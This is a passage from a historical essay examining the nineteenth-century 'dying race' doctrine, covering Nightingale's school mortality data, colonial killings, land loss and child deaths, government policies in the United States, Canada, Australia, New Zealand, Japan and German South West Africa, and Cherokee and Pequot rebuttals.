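| Ceylon | 14.5 | About 3 | 341 |
| Sierra Leone | 20 | 35 | 190 |
| Western Australia | Nearly 35 | 13 | 9 |

In England the yearly death rate was 9.2 per 1,000 for children aged five to ten and 5.3 for those aged ten to fifteen. Some pupils went home to die, so the schools' figures left them out. Nightingale allowed for them and judged that native pupils died at twice the rate of English children of the same age.

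Nightingale then looked at the causes of death. In Sierra Leone, smallpox, measles, whooping cough, scarlet fever and other fevers caused 182 of the 190 deaths. In Ceylon, the same diseases together with dysentery, diarrhoea and cholera caused 261 of 341. She concluded that "by far the greater part" of the mortality came from diseases that people could prevent or make milder. The smallpox deaths came from neglected vaccination, and the others from the bad drains, dirty water and crowded rooms that also killed children in English towns. Many of the schools stood on damp ground and had little ventilation, and most allowed no time for play on school days.

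Nightingale acknowledged that her data were weak. She began by conceding that a reader might find nothing in the paper, and said that this was why she had written it. Many schools had sent no figures. The alarming death rate for Western Australia was based on nine deaths among 66 pupils. One West African hospital kept such poor records that it attributed every death to diseases of the brain, nerves or liver.

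A larger problem with using her figures against the doctrine is that 531 of the 583 deaths were in Ceylon and Sierra Leone, and hardly anyone thought the peoples there were dying out. By her own account, the "decaying races" lived mainly in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. New Zealand sent no school returns, and Western Australia and Canada together reported only 36 deaths. Of Canada's 27 deaths, 21 were from consumption or scrofula, both forms of tuberculosis, and conditions in the schools did not sufficiently explain them. She suspected foul air in closed-up houses. Tuberculosis does spread through shared air, so opening the windows was good advice, although nobody identified the bacterium until 1882. She accepted that the school returns gave no appreciable evidence of why whole peoples were disappearing.

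Her wider argument drew on reports from officials and missionaries, who described native people recovering from terrible wounds better than Europeans did. She thought this was strong evidence against any natural tendency to disease. She wrote that such peoples would probably hold their numbers or slowly increase if left undisturbed in their own country. She blamed British settlers for drink, venereal disease and oppression, and wanted governments to reserve land for the tribes and suppress the liquor trade by force.

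She ended with the report of the Victorian committee that had heard William Hull attribute the extinction to Providence. The committee instead blamed the white occupation of the country, hunger from the loss of game, and ill-treatment, though it named drunkenness as the great cause and called the habit almost impossible to eradicate.

Nightingale did not oppose empire. She assumed that native children should attend schools designed to change them, and asked only how to do this without killing them. She thought that reserving land for a people without also Christianising them would be "preserving their barbarism". She also thought that peoples without towns lacked force of character, that "uncivilized" people were more susceptible to bad conditions, and that nobody need be surprised at the extinction of these "unhappy races". Even so, she treated the deaths as a problem that sanitary engineers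 and governments could act on, rather than as the result of a law of nature.

### Killing in Tasmania and California

In Tasmania, violence caused much of the Aboriginal population's collapse before disease completed it. Settlers spread their sheep over the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted, and from about 1824 to 1831 the two sides fought what became known as the Black War. Historians commonly estimate that the war killed more than 200 colonists and between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people, out of an Aboriginal population that was by then perhaps two thousand at most. Colonists also abducted many Aboriginal women, which prevented births.

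The Aboriginal figure is an estimate because the records cover colonists' deaths more fully than Aboriginal deaths. When Aboriginal people speared a shepherd in his hut, newspapers and officials recorded it, but colonists often attacked camps at night and had good reason to keep quiet afterwards. Keith Windschuttle, an Australian writer, argued in 2002 that the records support only about 120 killings, and that disease and the loss of women to white men destroyed the population. Requiring a credible record for each death guards against rumour, but it leaves out every unreported killing. His argument about disease has a similar weakness, because colonists recorded no great epidemic on the island before or during the war.

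Disease killed most of the survivors. Pneumonia and other chest infections caused most of the deaths among the people Robinson gathered for exile. They caught these infections in a crowded settlement where the government had moved them.

The most thorough count of killings is for California. For *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley searched newspapers, army reports, letters and memoirs. He found evidence that soldiers, militiamen and civilians killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Indians from 1846, when the United States seized California from Mexico, to 1873. The demographer Sherburne Cook had earlier estimated about 4,500, using fewer sources.

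Over much the same period, California's Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000. Madley's range for documented killings equals 8 to 13 per cent of that loss. The American government's *Handbook of American Indians* named massacre as the chief cause of the decline, but the documented killings are too few to confirm this directly. The remaining 87 to 92 per cent was not a natural loss, however. Families who fled from militiamen into the mountains in winter left their stores of acorns behind. Mining filled the salmon rivers with mud. Kidnappers sold women and children into forced labour, and people starved on reservations. If someone living under these conditions died of a fever, a doctor would have recorded the fever as the cause of death and left out the conditions.

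### Land and the deaths of children

New diseases probably explain most of the Māori decline up to 1840. The demographers Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, estimate about 4,000 Māori deaths a year between 1810 and 1840. Wars between tribes caused perhaps 700 of these a year, directly or indirectly. Scattered settlement slowed the epidemics, and newly introduced pigs and potatoes kept people better fed, which helped them resist infection.

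After 1840 loss of land became a more important cause of Māori deaths. By 1860 about 65 per cent of New Zealand's land had passed out of Māori ownership, and the government confiscated more during the wars of that decade. Pool and Kukutai find that in each region child deaths rose markedly after Māori lost their land, and that the rise took several decades to reverse. Families that lost their gardens, fisheries and forests ate worse and lived in more crowded conditions, and infections spread more easily. Te Ara puts Māori life expectancy at about 30 years before Europeans came. By 1891 it was 25 for men and 23 for women, even though the diseases were no longer new.

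The number of Māori children who died is uncertain. Pool's *Death rates and life expectancy* estimates that a quarter of Māori girls born in the 1890s died before nine months of age and half before the age of seven, compared with about 15 per cent of settlers' daughters by seven. His article with Kukutai gives a figure of 40 per cent before the first birthday, which is hard to reconcile with a quarter by nine months. On either estimate, Māori children died at much higher rates than settler children.

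Deaths rose after land was lost, region by region, which supports land loss as a cause. But districts that lost land also received settlers, and with them came more infection, drink and sometimes war. American records allow a sharper test. The Dawes Act of 1887 provided for allotment, the division of reservations into household plots, and by 1934 Indians had lost two-thirds of their remaining land. Officials carried out allotment at different times for different tribes and households. A woman whose family received its plot when she was a girl also spent more of her life under the policy than an older neighbour did.

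Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024), in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy on American Indian*, used these differences and the censuses of 1900 and 1910 to estimate that the policy raised child mortality among American Indians by a little more than 15 per cent. With further assumptions, they found that deaths among the young in general rose by nearly a third. Stanford's *Fatal Trade-Off* notes that the 15 per cent may be too low, because women who had died by 1910 could not tell the census-taker about their children. The estimate does not separate the effect of losing land from the rest of the policy, including the pressure to assimilate, but it does measure the effect of a law on people who had long been living with European diseases.

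### Did Melanesians lose the will to live?

In *Essays on the Depopulation of Melanesia* (1922), W. H. R. Rivers proposed a psychological explanation for the falling population of Melanesia, the islands from New Guinea to Fiji. Rivers was an English doctor and anthropologist who had treated shell-shocked officers during the First World War. Family histories he had collected in 1908 on Simbo, in the Solomon Islands, showed the share of childless marriages rising over three generations from about a fifth to about half.

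Rivers believed the islanders were losing interest in life. British officials had suppressed head-hunting, and the canoe-building, feasts and ceremonies that depended on it had disappeared too. He argued that people with nothing to look forward to died of illnesses they might have survived, and chose not to have children who would only grow up to work for white men. He proposed giving them new purposes, such as canoe races, and thought a pig's head might replace a human one in the old rites.

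Rivers's theory blamed colonial rule and suggested a remedy, rather than appealing to a law of racial decline. It could still serve the doctrine, because a government told that people were dying of despair might see less need for doctors. S. M. Lambert, an American physician who treated Pacific islanders for many years, dismissed the psychological explanation and blamed introduced diseases. The geographer Tim Bayliss-Smith has since argued that infertility from venereal infections such as gonorrhoea fits the Simbo figures better. He also suspects that Rivers saw in the islanders the shell shock he knew from his hospital.

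Settlers had said something similar about the Māori. Pool (2016), in *Maori Health, Colonization and Post-Colonization*, writes that colonists noticed how few children there were and blamed a lost will to reproduce, when the children were actually dying. Family histories collected from memory could also hide such deaths, if relatives did not mention babies who had died at birth. Despair may well have made sick people sicker, as Mr Davis believed of the exiled Tasmanians. But Rivers had no measure of despair to compare with the effects of disease, and the population of the Solomon Islands later grew without a return to head-hunting.

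### What colonists could have prevented

Before the twentieth century, colonists could not vaccinate against measles or influenza, or cure tuberculosis. Pool describes Victorian medicine as almost useless to Māori, with smallpox vaccination as a partial exception. Once ships began to arrive, therefore, no one could have prevented a large share of the deaths in the first epidemics. A complete ban on contact was hardly possible, because traders, missionaries and many native people wanted contact.

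Unlike other epidemic diseases of the time, smallpox could be prevented by a vaccine, which Edward Jenner published in 1798. In 1832 the US Congress paid for the vaccination of Indians, but Secretary of War Lewis Cass ordered surgeons not to go far up the Missouri River. In 1837 smallpox reached the Mandan, who lived upriver. They were already hungry, cold rain had confined them to crowded lodges, and most of them died. Further north, Hudson's Bay Company traders vaccinated Cree and other customers during the same epidemic, and many of them escaped the disease.

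Quarantine was older than vaccination and could stop diseases that no doctor understood. In November 1918 a ship from Auckland brought influenza to Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's control, and about a fifth of the population died. In the same weeks, the American governor of the neighbouring islands, whose people were also Samoan, kept infected ships away, and nobody there died of it. Any government also knew how to provide food, clean water and nursing, as Squire and Nightingale both said in their own time.

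The records are too poor to divide the deaths into natural and man-made shares, and even complete records would not make it possible. Suppose that measles kills 50 in every 1,000 people who are well fed and housed, and 200 in every 1,000 who have been driven off their land. In a displaced community of 1,000, measles kills 200 people, 150 of whom would have lived if they had kept their land. Those 150 deaths were due to both measles and the loss of land, so counting the deaths from each cause and adding them gives more than the number of dead. A writer who reports only one of the two figures can make the same epidemic look either unavoidable or criminal.

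The balance also changed with time and place. Disease caused most of the loss around Sydney in 1789 and in New Zealand before 1840, and the British authorities could have prevented little of it, except perhaps by not bringing smallpox scabs to Sydney. In eastern Tasmania in the 1820s, killings, the abduction of women and the theft of land probably reduced the population more than any infection did. By the 1890s, Māori and American Indian children were dying mostly of diseases that their grandparents had already been exposed to, and governments had taken their families' land or helped others to buy it. The doctrine was most popular in those later decades, when natural causes explained the deaths least well.

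## How governments used the doctrine

The claim that nobody was to blame for native peoples dying out mattered most when politicians and officials used it to set policy. It helped them describe removal as inevitable, plan for land they expected to become empty, and limit their duties to those still alive.

### Events without agents

The Indian Removal Act of 1830 let the American president negotiate treaties to move the Indian nations east of the Mississippi to land further west. President Andrew Jackson had already presented this as a rescue in his first annual message, in December 1829. *Andrew Jackson Speaks*, a collection of his statements, quotes him as saying that the fate of the vanished eastern tribes "surely awaits" the Choctaw, Cherokee and Creek if they stay within the states. According to Teach US History's *Andrew Jackson and Indian Removal*, a House committee agreed in 1830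 that removal promised "the best prospect of perpetuating their race".

Jackson reported on the progress of Indian removal in his second annual message, on 6 December 1830. The National Archives' *President Andrew Jackson's Message to Congress 'On Indian Removal'* prints much of it. He wrote that the tribes who once lived in the East "were annihilated or have melted away" to make room for white people. The first verb leaves out who annihilated them, and the second makes their disappearance sound like a natural process. He called settlers "waves of population and civilization". But he named the federal government when describing what he presented as its generosity, writing that it "kindly offers" the Indian a new home and would pay for the journey.

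Elsewhere in the message, Jackson said that true philanthropy accepts the disappearance of tribes "as it does the extinction of one generation to make room for another". He was making the verdict claim through a comparison, and the comparison is a bad one because a dying generation normally leaves its land to its children.

Jackson also said that events the federal government "can not control" had made the Indians discontented in their old homes. The main events were laws by which Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi claimed authority over Indian land, and Jackson had refused to use federal power against them. The House could also have rejected the Removal Act, which passed by 102 votes to 97 and would have failed if three members had changed sides. The Cherokee population was growing, although Jackson spoke of a "progress of decay" that was reducing the Indians' numbers. The Cherokee counted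 about 13,600 of their people in the East in their 1825 census, and the federal government counted about 16,500 ten years later.

Andrew Jackson's administration negotiated almost 70 removal treaties, which moved nearly 50,000 people and opened 25 million acres to white settlement and slavery. About 4,000 of 16,000 Cherokee died on the forced march of 1838–39. Jackson had openly told Congress that removal would let Mississippi and Alabama grow in "population, wealth, and power". Describing the tribes' decline as fate made that gain look like a by-product of something already under way.

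In January 1851 Peter Burnett, the governor of California, told legislators to expect a war of extermination to continue until the Indian race was extinct. He called this destiny "beyond the power or wisdom of man to avert". Johnston-Dodds (2002) quotes him in *California and the Indian Wars* and notes that the state constitution let the governor call out the militia. In 1851 and 1852 the legislature authorised $1.1 million of borrowing to pay for expeditions against Indians. Yet according to a newspaper summary in *1851 History of California Indians*, Burnett's message also blamed the trouble on something people could have dealt with, Washington's failure to make treaties with the Indians for their land.

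### Land that would soon be vacant

In British Columbia, governments wrote the possibility of population decline into the rules for reserve land. When the colony joined Canada in 1871, the federal government took charge of Indian affairs, but the province kept the public land from which reserves had to come. Ottawa proposed 80 acres for each Indian family, and the province thought 10 were enough. In *The Lands We Lost*, a history for the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, Ware (1974) reports that the two governments agreed in 1875 that reserves would grow or shrink with the number of people on them. Any land the government took off a reserve would go back to the province.

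The rule applied to population growth as well as decline, so it did not assume extinction. But it gave the province a financial interest in falling numbers, and in February 1907 Premier Richard McBride's cabinet tried to claim reserve land. *McBride of McKenna-McBride* (Roy, 2011) describes the cabinet's order, which cited figures showing that the Indian population had fallen from 25,616 in 1893 to 24,523 in 1901, while reserve land had grown from 480,505 to 525,846 acres. The order called this far more than the Indians reasonably needed and said they should surrender the surplus to the province.

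Those figures amount to a 4 per cent fall in population and a rise from about 19 to 21 acres a head. Roy puts the population at around 25,000 throughout 1881 to 1921, so the cabinet was treating a small dip as a trend. Acreage was also a poor measure of what people had to live on. In 1881 the reserve commissioner Peter O'Reilly gave the Soda Creek Band 1,100 acres on a steep hillside, of which, by his own account, barely 45 were fit for farming.

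Under the order, a band that grew was supposed to get more land, but in practice the province blocked the ways to get it. An amendment to the land law barred "any of the aborigines of this continent" from buying Crown land without the cabinet's special permission, and in 1908 the province announced it would allot no more reserves. It sold its claim on surrendered reserve land to white settlers for $2.50 an acre, when other land sold for as much as $150.

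A joint commission of the two governments reviewed all the reserves between 1912 and 1916. The Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs' *The McKenna McBride Agreement* notes that the commission could reduce a reserve only if most of the band's adult men consented. A federal law of 1920 let the government make the reductions without their consent. Ware puts the land lost in this way at more than 36,000 acres. The commission also added a larger area to other reserves, but most of that land was worth much less.

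### Comfort for the dying

Featherston's remark about the dying pillow implied that colonists owed the Māori only a comfortable death. A pamphlet, *Extract from a speech delivered by Dr. Featherston*, gives the version he used at the election meeting in Wellington on 21 February 1866. He estimated that the Māori population had fallen from between 80,000 and 100,000 to at most 40,000 in twenty years, and predicted that only a "mere handful" would be left in another twenty. He asked what use there was in "hatching Native policies for a race which you cannot possibly preserve". Twenty years later the census counted more than 40,000 Māori.

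In the same speech Featherston, the superintendent, or elected head, of Wellington province, took credit for helping to subdue "rebel natives" and for removing obstacles to buying the Manawatū block, a large area north of Wellington. He had just called the land's owners past saving, and a buyer who expects the sellers to die out has little reason to consider how their grandchildren will live. Buller watched him pay £25,000 for the block, according to the Otago Daily Times.

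The forecast did not always lead to neglect, even in Featherston's own administration. The *Provincial Council Opening Speech* of 1866 proposed a school at Ōtaki that would feed, clothe and teach Māori children, as the only known means of "retarding the extinction of the native race". The money was to come from endowments already set aside for Māori, so the plan would have cost the colonists little. Stafford and Williams (2006) find in *Smoothing the Pillow of a Dying Race* that New Zealand's policy between 1872 and 1914 assumed that the state had to act to keep Māori alive. Even Alfred Domett, a politician hostile to the humanitarians, defended the harsh enforcement of colonial law as the only way the race might survive.

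The forecast of extinction could also be used to argue against force. *The Maoris Dying Out*, an 1884 editorial in the Lyttelton Times, relied on Buller's low estimate of 30,000 Māori to argue that they could no longer threaten anyone. It therefore called the colony's Armed Constabulary a costly farce and recommended patient negotiation. It also quoted Featherston, and took his words as a reason to treat a beaten opponent kindly.

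In Australia the image of the pillow became a common description of "protection", the policy of keeping Aboriginal people on supervised reserves. The Age, a Melbourne newspaper, applied the idea to the colony of Victoria in a January 1888 editorial on a report about six government and mission stations. The stations housed 453 people and had recorded 27 births and 25 deaths in the year. The newspaper recognised that numbers were holding up but still took it "for granted that the aboriginal race is doomed". It attributed this to a natural law "clearly beneficial to mankind at large", and thought the colonists need only make Aboriginal people's "last days as free from misery as we can".

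The editorial then argued on economic grounds that once people of mixed descent had left, the government could gather the remaining 250 or so on one station and open the other reserves to European settlers. Carolyn Briggs, a Boonwurrung elder, calls the reserves a "soothing pillow for a dying race" in a film clip on Australian Screen. The site's curator adds that the reserves in fact helped Aboriginal people to survive, which fits the Age's own count of births and deaths.

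### Absorption as the only survival

The people the Age expected to leave the stations were leaving under an act Victoria had passed in December 1886. The act changed the legal definition of "aboriginal" to exclude most people of mixed descent, whom the law called half-castes. According to Find & Connect, an Australian guide to records of children in care, it began a policy of forcing them off missions and reserves. Older people and some with close ties to a station could stay.

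Alfred Deakin, Victoria's chief secretary and later prime minister of Australia, introduced the bill on behalf of the Board for the Protection of the Aborigines. He told parliament that its main purposes were to make half-castes "useful members of society" and gradually relieve the state of the cost of keeping them (Victorian Parliament, *Aborigines Protection Law Amendment Bill*). Those in need would get rations for three years, clothing for five and blankets for seven. After that they would have to live as other colonists did, though without the land or savings that many colonists had.

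The Legislative Assembly took the bill from its second reading to its third in one sitting. A member named Brown called this "hasty legislation with a vengeance". Members removed the harshest clause, which would have allowed up to a year in prison for an able-bodied half-caste found living with Aboriginal people and unable to explain himself. The act still divided families, because parents and their grown children could fall on different sides of the definition. Find & Connect's *Aborigines Act 1910, Victoria* records that the 1910 act abolished the distinction. In 1901, in a passage quoted by Australian Book Review, Deakin had predicted that in another century Australia would be "a White Continent".

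Other Australian governments took Aboriginal children in order to absorb them into the white population. A Western Australian law of 1905 made an official called the chief protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal and "half-caste" child under sixteen. A. O. Neville, who held that post and its successor from 1915 to 1940, expected people of full Aboriginal descent to die out within a century. He wanted to merge people of mixed descent into the white population by controlling where they grew up and whom they married. In 1937 he asked a conference of officials in Canberra whether Australia was to have a million Black people or to absorb them and "eventually forget that there ever were any aborigines in Australia". The conference resolved that the destiny of people of mixed descent lay in absorption.

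*Bringing Them Home*, the 1997 report of a national inquiry, concluded that authorities had removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from about 1910 to 1970. The range is wide because the records are poor. Absorption was the declared aim for the group as a whole, though some officials took children because they believed them to be neglected.

Duncan Campbell Scott ran Canada's Department of Indian Affairs from 1913 to 1932. He was also a well-known poet, and in "The Onondaga Madonna" he described a woman of "a weird and waning race". As an official, he asked a parliamentary committee in 1920 to support a bill that made schooling compulsory and let the government remove a person's Indian status without consent. "I want to get rid of the Indian problem," he said, adding that he wanted to continue until the body politic had absorbed every Indian in Canada. In 1931 he wrote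 that Indians would disappear as a separate people "not by race extinction but by gradual assimilation".

Scott's main instrument was the residential school, which took children from their families. In 1907 Peter Bryce, the department's medical officer, collected returns from fifteen such schools on the prairies. Of the 1,537 pupils enrolled since the schools opened, nearly a quarter had died, most of them from tuberculosis. Scott wrote in 1914 that half the children who had passed through the schools had not lived to benefit from their education. He gave no source for the figure, but he believed it and still made attendance compulsory six years later. He had also ended Bryce's regular reports on health in the schools.

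Japan's Hokkaido Former Aborigines Protection Act of 1899, passed with no European power involved, offered the Ainu land and schooling and framed both as a rescue. *Race, Resistance and the Ainu of Japan*, a 1996 history by Richard Siddle, describes politicians and officials who presented the Ainu as losing a struggle for survival against incoming Japanese, and who thought the emperor's government owed the Ainu some help. The act offered each Ainu household that wished to farm up to 15,000 *tsubo*, about 12 acres, while an 1897 law let a Japanese settler apply for a hundred times as much.

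Under Japan's Hokkaido Former Aborigines Protection Act of 1899, the government could take back any plot it had granted to an Ainu family if the family had not cultivated it within fifteen years, and the family could not freely sell the land. The act also provided seeds, tools, medical aid and separate schools that taught in Japanese. Part of the money came from the Ainu's own communal funds, which officials managed. The Ainu population had stayed close to 17,000 for decades, but the number of Japanese settlers had grown to nearly a million, and the Ainu had lost their fishing and hunting grounds. The government treated the resulting poverty as a failure to farm. Japan did not repeal the act until 1997.

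### Collecting in place of protecting

Anthropologists later called the hurried recording of languages, customs and objects from peoples the collectors expected to vanish "salvage anthropology". Buller called for this work in his 1884 speech in Wellington. He forecast that only a remnant of the Māori would be left, then told the Philosophical Society that it had an "absolute duty" to gather materials for their future historians. He had gone through fifteen volumes of the colony's scientific journal and found only three dozen articles about the Māori among more than a thousand.

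In the discussion, reported by the Otago Daily Times, three listeners doubted that the Māori population was decreasing. One, a Mr Waterhouse, pointed to the official statistics and the high proportion of children. Buller replied that the census was unreliable. Another member, Dr Hector, suggested preserving the evidence given in the Native Land Court, which settled Māori land titles, making the land easier to sell. Buller agreed and said that the people named in those titles were dying quickly. At least one doctor was present, but the newspaper's account includes no proposal to investigate the causes of death.

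Roy lists the anthropologist Franz Boas among those who believed that the Indians of British Columbia were vanishing. Boas collected stories and skulls there. "It is most unpleasant work to steal bones from a grave," he wrote in 1888, adding that somebody had to do it. This makes sense only on the assumption that the relatives alive at the time would soon be gone, leaving no one to object.

Scott's department went further and caused the loss that collectors feared. Canada had banned the potlatch, a ceremony of feasting and gift-giving central to life on the Pacific coast, in 1885. In December 1921 Daniel Cranmer, a Kwakwa̱ka̱ʼwakw man, held a large one on Village Island. The authorities prosecuted the guests and jailed some of them, but offered lighter treatment to those whose communities gave up their masks and other ceremonial property. Officials sent most of this property to museums in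 Ottawa and Toronto and sold some to a New York collector.

Salvage work still had lasting value. Communities have used the recordings and notes to revive languages, and Land Court minutes have supported Māori land claims. Collectors usually lacked the power to stop a land sale or open a hospital. The fault lay in treating the record as a substitute for secure land and medical care, which would have cost a government many times more than a museum collection.

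### The order to kill in German South West Africa

Talk of a natural struggle between races could also accompany deliberate killing. Arthur Atkinson, a settler who fought in New Zealand's wars, wrote in 1863 that he lay in wait to shoot Māori without anger, as "a sort of scientific duty". Te Ara notes that he had read Darwin's *Origin of Species* nine months earlier. Atkinson was describing only his own feelings, but in German South West Africa, now Namibia, the commanding general used similar language while ordering the destruction of a people.

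The Herero, cattle herders who were losing land and stock to German settlers and traders, rebelled against colonial rule in January 1904. General Lothar von Trotha defeated them at the Waterberg in August and drove the survivors into the Omaheke desert, where his troops guarded the waterholes. On 2 October he proclaimed that within German territory "every Herero, with or without a gun, with or without cattle, will be shot". He added that he would accept no more women and children and would drive them back or have his men fire at them. Two days later he told the general staff in Berlin that the uprising was the beginning of a racial struggle and that the Herero nation had to be destroyed.

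Berlin cancelled the order in December, and the army put the survivors in camps. It soon imprisoned the Nama too, a neighbouring people who had joined the war that autumn. The army's own figures show that 7,682 prisoners, about 45 per cent, had died by March 1907. A count in 1911 found about 15,000 Herero, down from a commonly estimated 80,000 in 1904, and about 10,000 Nama, down from an estimated 20,000. The earlier numbers are uncertain, but few historians now dispute that this was genocide. The government confiscated both peoples' land, and soldiers shipped prisoners' skulls to Berlin for racial research.

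In 1909 Trotha defended himself in a newspaper by writing that humane feelings could not set aside Darwin's law of the survival of the fittest. The doctrine usually left a law of nature to do its work, but Trotha claimed to be carrying it out. Theodor Leutwein, the colony's governor, knew the same theories and opposed him, partly because the settlers needed Herero as herdsmen and labourers. In *Absolute Destruction* (2005), the historian Isabel Hull traces the killing mainly to the German army's habits, above all its insistence on total victory, rather than to racial ideology. Her account explains well why a failed encirclement turned into a pursuit to the death, but less well why Trotha wrote of race to his own superiors, who did not need a public excuse.

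### Cause or excuse?

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe made the best-known argument that the doctrine was secondary. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), he argues that settlers eliminate native societies to put a new society on their land. In his view, they justify this with race, religion and ideas of progress, but their motive is access to territory. Wolfe counts killing, removal, splitting up communal land and absorption as elimination, because each leaves fewer people with a claim to the country. He distinguishes elimination from genocide, though he says it sometimes becomes genocide. James Belich, writing in Te Ara, similarly judges that racial theory was always more useful to Europeans than accurate.

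If Wolfe is right, land loss should come before the doctrine as well as after it, and should continue when people stop believing the forecast. There is good evidence of both. In British Columbia, Joseph Trutch, the official in charge of colonial land, was cutting reserves in the 1860s, four decades before McBride's cabinet cited a falling population. Settlers there complained that Indians were not using the land, an argument that did not depend on whether Indians were dying out. Roy finds no direct evidence that McBride believed in a vanishing race, but land sales brought in almost a quarter of his government's revenue in 1909–10. Frank Oliver, the federal minister for Indian affairs, said openly that if it came to a question between Indians and whites, the government would have to provide for the interests of the whites.

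The strongest evidence comes from the United States. Jackson argued that Indians would die out unless they gave up their land in the East. Supporters of allotment in the 1880s predicted instead that Indians would survive, and that forecast also helped justify taking Indian land.

Wolfe's thesis is much less useful for explaining why governments facing similar demands for land acted differently. It is also hard to test, because he counts both killing people and sending them to school as elimination, so almost any policy seems to confirm it. Historians who give ideas more weight, such as Brantlinger and Dippie, need cases to support their view in which the demand for land stayed the same but the forecast of extinction changed what officials did. Private papers are better evidence of this than speeches, because the speakers had something to excuse. A decision that followed from the forecast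 but brought settlers no land would be even better evidence.

Upper Canada in 1836 comes close to such a case. The previous lieutenant governor, Sir John Colborne, had settled Indians in farming villages with schools, and Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Manitoulin Island Treaties* quotes a report describing their progress. His successor, Sir Francis Bond Head, arrived that January and thought the villages useless. *Upper Canada Considers a Policy of Indian Removal and Indian Extinction* (2018) quotes him as writing, "We have only to bear patiently with them for a short time." Anishinabek News' *The accidental treaties* says he chose the islands around Manitoulin, in Lake Huron, for people he thought doomed to live out their last decades. He signed one treaty that opened the islands to any Indians who wished to move there, and another in which the Saugeen surrendered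 1.5 million acres on the mainland.

Binnema and Hutchings (2004) connect Head's plan to Romantic ideas about native life, and those ideas probably explain why he dropped Colborne's villages. Manitoulin was also a real concession, which a governor who cared only about land had no reason to make. But Head was under pressure too. Settlers near Lake Simcoe were already demanding that the government send the Indians north. In London, a parliamentary committee wanted to cut the £20,000 a year that Britain spent on Indian affairs, and the Colonial Office had asked Head for proposals in January 1836 (Government of Canada, 1983). His belief shaped the treaties, but it did not create the demand for the land. In 1862 the government took back most of Manitoulin in a new treaty.

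In Victoria, politicians used the forecast to question spending on Aboriginal people. On 7 October 1886, two months before the half-caste bill passed, the Assembly considered a grant of £10,584, more than the year before. The Victorian Parliament's *The Aborigines* records that Brown, the member who later complained of haste, asked why the cost was rising when the race was dying out. Deakin agreed that Aboriginal people were "a nearly extinct race" and that the expense "ought to become less and less". Members still approved the whole sum.

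The doctrine led members to expect that the people on the stations would die out and the cost would fall without any new law. But births were keeping up with deaths, so Deakin pointed to the bill that would remove people of mixed descent from the state's care. Members wanted to save money, and nobody in the exchange mentioned land. Because they believed Aboriginal people were nearly extinct, they saw the growing budget as a mistake to correct, when it could have been a sign that the people were surviving.

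These cases suggest that the doctrine seldom started dispossession. Settlers who held other theories also wanted the land, and they usually got it. The prediction that these peoples would die out had more influence on what governments did for them after taking their land, such as how long they paid for food, whether they planned for later generations, and whether they welcomed a rise in births.

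## What the peoples declared dying said and did

Many of the people Europeans declared dying read the forecasts and answered them. Few denied that their numbers had fallen, but they disputed the cause, whether the fall had to continue, and who should be held responsible. Most of the surviving replies come from people educated in mission or government schools who were writing for readers with power over them. The replies are therefore better evidence of what the writers thought would persuade those readers than of what their neighbours believed.

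### Georgia or the will of heaven

In January 1829, almost a year before Jackson's first message to Congress, the Cherokee Nation's newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix, ran an editorial about the belief that heaven meant Indians to "become extinct and give way to the white man". The writer, probably the editor Elias Boudinot, remarked that people who held this doctrine acted consistently with it, because they either neglected Indians or tried to hasten their end. A century and a half later, Dippie similarly described the belief as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

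The editorial argued that other tribes had fallen because colonists took away their rights, broke up their governments and shrank their land, as Georgia was now trying to do to the Cherokee. It rejected the claim that the Indians' nature or mere contact with white people was to blame. The writer pointed to Cherokee farms and schools, and to 800 copies of a Cherokee hymn book then on the press. He admitted that nobody could read God's plans from such things, but they were hard to reconcile with the belief that contact with civilisation killed Indians.

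He also predicted that removal would "cut a vital string in their national existence". Removal killed thousands, but the survivors rebuilt their government in what is now Oklahoma, and the Cherokee Nation has more than 450,000 citizens today.

Leaders of the Cherokee Nation conceded much more in the *Memorial of the Cherokees*, which they wrote to Congress that December in Cherokee and English. They said that by God's will "the red man of America has become small", and that the northern tribes were nearly extinct. Then they asked, "Shall we, who are remnants, share the same fate?", assuming that Congress could decide the answer.

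The rest of their case was legal. They argued that they had inherited the land and never given it up. They asked why the United States had needed their consent to treaties if they were tenants it could turn out at will. This undermined the claim that their extinction was a verdict of nature, because breaking a treaty is a human decision.

According to *The Cherokee Memorials*, an anthology's introduction to these petitions, Cherokee citizens sent twelve more of their own. A Cherokee Nation delegation presented a further memorial in May 1830. It carries the note "Read, and laid upon the table", meaning the House set it aside. Jackson signed the Removal Act eighteen days later.

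Boudinot eventually decided that Georgia would never stop and that Washington would never step in. In 1835 he joined a small group that signed away the eastern land without the Cherokee government's authority, and other Cherokees killed him for it in 1839. He had come to believe that his people would perish if they stayed, but he thought white Americans would be the cause. In September 1832 the Cherokee Phoenix had likewise cited the settlers' "deep rooted hostility" as its reason for expecting the "utter extermination" of the Indians then at war in the north-west.

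### A Pequot in Boston

William Apess was a Methodist minister and a member of the Pequot, a Connecticut people whom English colonists had nearly destroyed in the 1630s. In January 1836 he gave a lecture in Boston, *Eulogy on King Philip*. It praised Metacom, whom the English called King Philip, who had led a war against the New England colonies in 1675. Apess described a "deep rooted popular opinion" that God had made Indians "on purpose for destruction", and said it was blasphemy for people to blame God for their own wickedness.

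Apess attacked the verdict claim as much as the cause claim. He said colonists who thanked the Lord for killing Indians to make room were like people who wish their friends dead to get their property. Plague had struck London, and cholera had just killed many people in Europe and America. Apess said he would disown any Indian who rejoiced over those deaths.

He also noticed, long before Crosby, that the epidemics had struck "a people who had never been used to them". He went too far in claiming that colonists had carried the diseases to New England on purpose, since there is no good evidence of this in the early epidemics there.

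Apess wrote in the style of the doctrine when it suited him, describing himself as almost the last of his race, "still lingering upon the shores of time". But he had just helped the Mashpee, a Wampanoag community on Cape Cod, win back much of their self-government from Massachusetts, and he ended by asking for one law for everybody. In 1851 the narrator of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* still called the Pequots, who live in Connecticut today, "extinct as the ancient Medes".

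### Like the moa

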